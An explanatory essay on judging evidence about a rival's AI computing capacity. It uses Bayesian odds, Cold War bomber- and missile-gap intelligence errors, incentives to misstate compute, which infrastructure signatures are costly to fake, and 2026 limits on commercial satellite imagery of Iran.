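Any new sign, like a rival's silence, is evidence only if it is likelier under one explanation than another. The calculation is simplest with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if A is true ÷ chance of the sign if B is true)

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a campus is preparing for a large training run (A) and an 80% chance that it is an ordinary cloud business (B). The odds of A are 1 to 4. A new image shows workers laying cable ducts between two data halls, which the analyst considers 60% likely under A and 20% likely under B. This evidence is three times as likely under A, so the odds become 3 to 4, or about a 43% chance that the campus is preparing for a large training run.

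If a newspaper then describes the ducts based on the same image, the analyst should not change the estimate again. More cooling towers wouldn't change it either, because a growing cloud business needs them just as much.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

American intelligence had to interpret a sign of this kind in April 1955, when *NSC Briefing* (1955), prepared for the National Security Council, reported that observers had seen as many as ten new Soviet heavy jet bombers flying in formation during rehearsals for the May Day parade. Only one had appeared the year before. Earlier estimates had assumed that series production would not begin until the third quarter of 1955, so the briefing concluded that the program was "substantially more advanced" than expected.

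Raising the estimate was reasonable, because ten bombers in the air together must be ten different bombers. But a government that owned only ten would have wanted to show all of them, so the sighting was poor evidence that it had many more.

At an air show that July, the Soviets flew the same ten bombers past the reviewing stand six times, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). MiGFlug's *The M-4 Bison* instead reports that observers saw roughly 28 aircraft, from which the CIA projected 800 by 1960. It adds that the Soviet Union built only about 93 Bisons, the type on display. Historians still debate whether Moscow meant to deceive anyone or Western analysts misled themselves.

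In July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases. None had any Bison bombers, according to *Metz, France*, a museum's page on the U-2. The false belief that the Soviets led in bombers, known as the bomber gap, then lost its support within the U.S. government, and the White House could refuse the Air Force's requests for extra B-52s.

A similar mistake followed with missiles. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, blame it on Soviet secrecy, poor collection, biased analysis, false announcements and real success in Soviet missile tests. In February 1959, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organised mass production of intercontinental missiles. A CIA paper that June accepted his claim as fact.

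In a 1960 estimate, the US Air Force expected about 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. The later estimate of 10 to 25 launchers suggests that the Air Force's figure was too high by a factor of 8 to 20, and the Army and Navy's by a factor of 2 to 5. Bird and Bird point out that the service with the most to gain from a large Soviet threat made the largest overestimate.

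The Americans also had to rule out missiles elsewhere, which photographs of empty sites could not do. That took satellites able to cover nearly all the possible launch areas and a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, who reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. Proving that a country has no hidden AI data center would be harder, because more ordinary buildings look like data centers than like missile sites.

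American intelligence had made the opposite mistake in 1949, when it expected the first Soviet atomic bomb about four years later than it came. The Soviet government had kept the work secret but had made no false claims about its progress.

Governments and AI companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate their computing. A government may exaggerate its capacity to impress or deter a rival, and a founder may exaggerate a company's chip supply to reassure investors. A Chinese laboratory may understate its computing so that its methods look better and export controls look less urgent. Corvino suspected that DeepSeek had understated its chip-hours and multiplied the reported figure by 1.5, though that correction is a guess.

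When a rival understates the computing it used, outsiders can also overestimate its next model. If DeepSeek used 1.5 times as much computing as it reported, analysts who judge its methods by the model's performance and the reported figure will overestimate their efficiency by a factor of 1.5. If they then apply that efficiency to a new site whose chips they have counted correctly, they will overestimate the site's effective compute by the same factor.

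### Which signatures are costly to fake

A press release about a data center costs almost nothing, but a convincing decoy would be expensive. Epoch AI's worldwide cost model puts buildings, land and utility works at $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and computing equipment at another $26 billion. At those rates, an empty copy of the running part of Horinger would cost about $2 billion, compared with $6.4 billion for the original with its computing equipment.

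A state could put dummy fans on a cheap building to mislead analysts who have only ordinary images, but it would need real heat to mislead analysts who also have thermal images. Running 170 MW of heaters for a year would cost about $75 million at five cents per kilowatt-hour. Heat is therefore better evidence than fans, but it doesn't prove that a building contains chips, because a large state could afford to fake it.

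A released model's ability is much harder to exaggerate, because outsiders can download the weights and test them on private tasks the model hasn't seen.

The table applies three tests to each signature, the last being whether it would survive a break in trade, travel and publication.

| Signature | What it shows | How easily a rival can fake or hide it | Whether it survives a break |
|---|---|---|---|
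| Buildings and cooling | Power capacity and construction dates | Expensive to fake at full size; small sites are easier to hide | Yes, for states with satellites |
| Heat | Whether equipment is running | Heaters can imitate it; water can absorb it | Yes, for states with thermal satellites |
| Load pattern | A possible training run | Disguising it uses extra compute | Only through spying or hidden meters |
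| Customs and sales records | Movements of chips | False paperwork is cheap | Partly, through third countries |
| Teardowns | Who made a chip and how | Very hard to fake | Only while samples can be obtained |
| Papers and job advertisements | Methods and staff | Easy to leave out or falsify | Mostly not |
| Downloadable models | What those models can do | Hard to exaggerate, easy to withhold | Existing copies do; new releases may stop |
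| Official and company figures | What the rival wants others to believe | Very easy to falsify | Perhaps, but with fewer ways to check them |
| Secret documents | Plans and unreleased results | A rival can plant false ones | Yes, at the risk of discovery |

Observable signs of buildings and electricity use are the most likely to remain available. They help outsiders estimate the number of chips, but uncertainty about that number contributes little to the error in the final estimate. Papers and new models are the best public evidence of a rival's methods, and these could disappear.

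### Limits on commercial images

Independent researchers could also lose access to satellite images of the buildings. On April 4, 2026, during the war with Iran, the Californian satellite company Planet Labs told customers it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region. Shakil (2026) reported that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do this. Planet had already imposed a 14-day delay on images in March. The new policy applied retroactively from March 9, according to the company's email, which The Wire (2026) quoted.

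Vantor, another large American provider, also limited who could use its images of the conflict, but denied that the government had asked it to. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reports that journalists had been using such images to investigate a missile strike on a girls' school. Vantor supplied the August image of Horinger that Cottier and Bye relied on.

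A two-week delay would matter little to someone studying a data center that takes years to build. An indefinite block on new images of China would be much more serious, because independent researchers could no longer count the fans on new buildings. They would still have older images and might be able to buy new ones from Airbus, a European company that already supplies Epoch AI. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites could still show new roofs. Images from the Sentinel program remained available for at least part of the Iranian conflict zone. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026) carried one from March 13, within the period for which Planet was withholding images.

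Governments with their own satellites would still have imagery, but the public would have to take official estimates largely on trust, as it did during the bomber gap. In November 1956, the CIA began issuing new figures for Bison production without revealing that they came from U-2 photographs, and the public argument continued even though the agency had the evidence to settle it.
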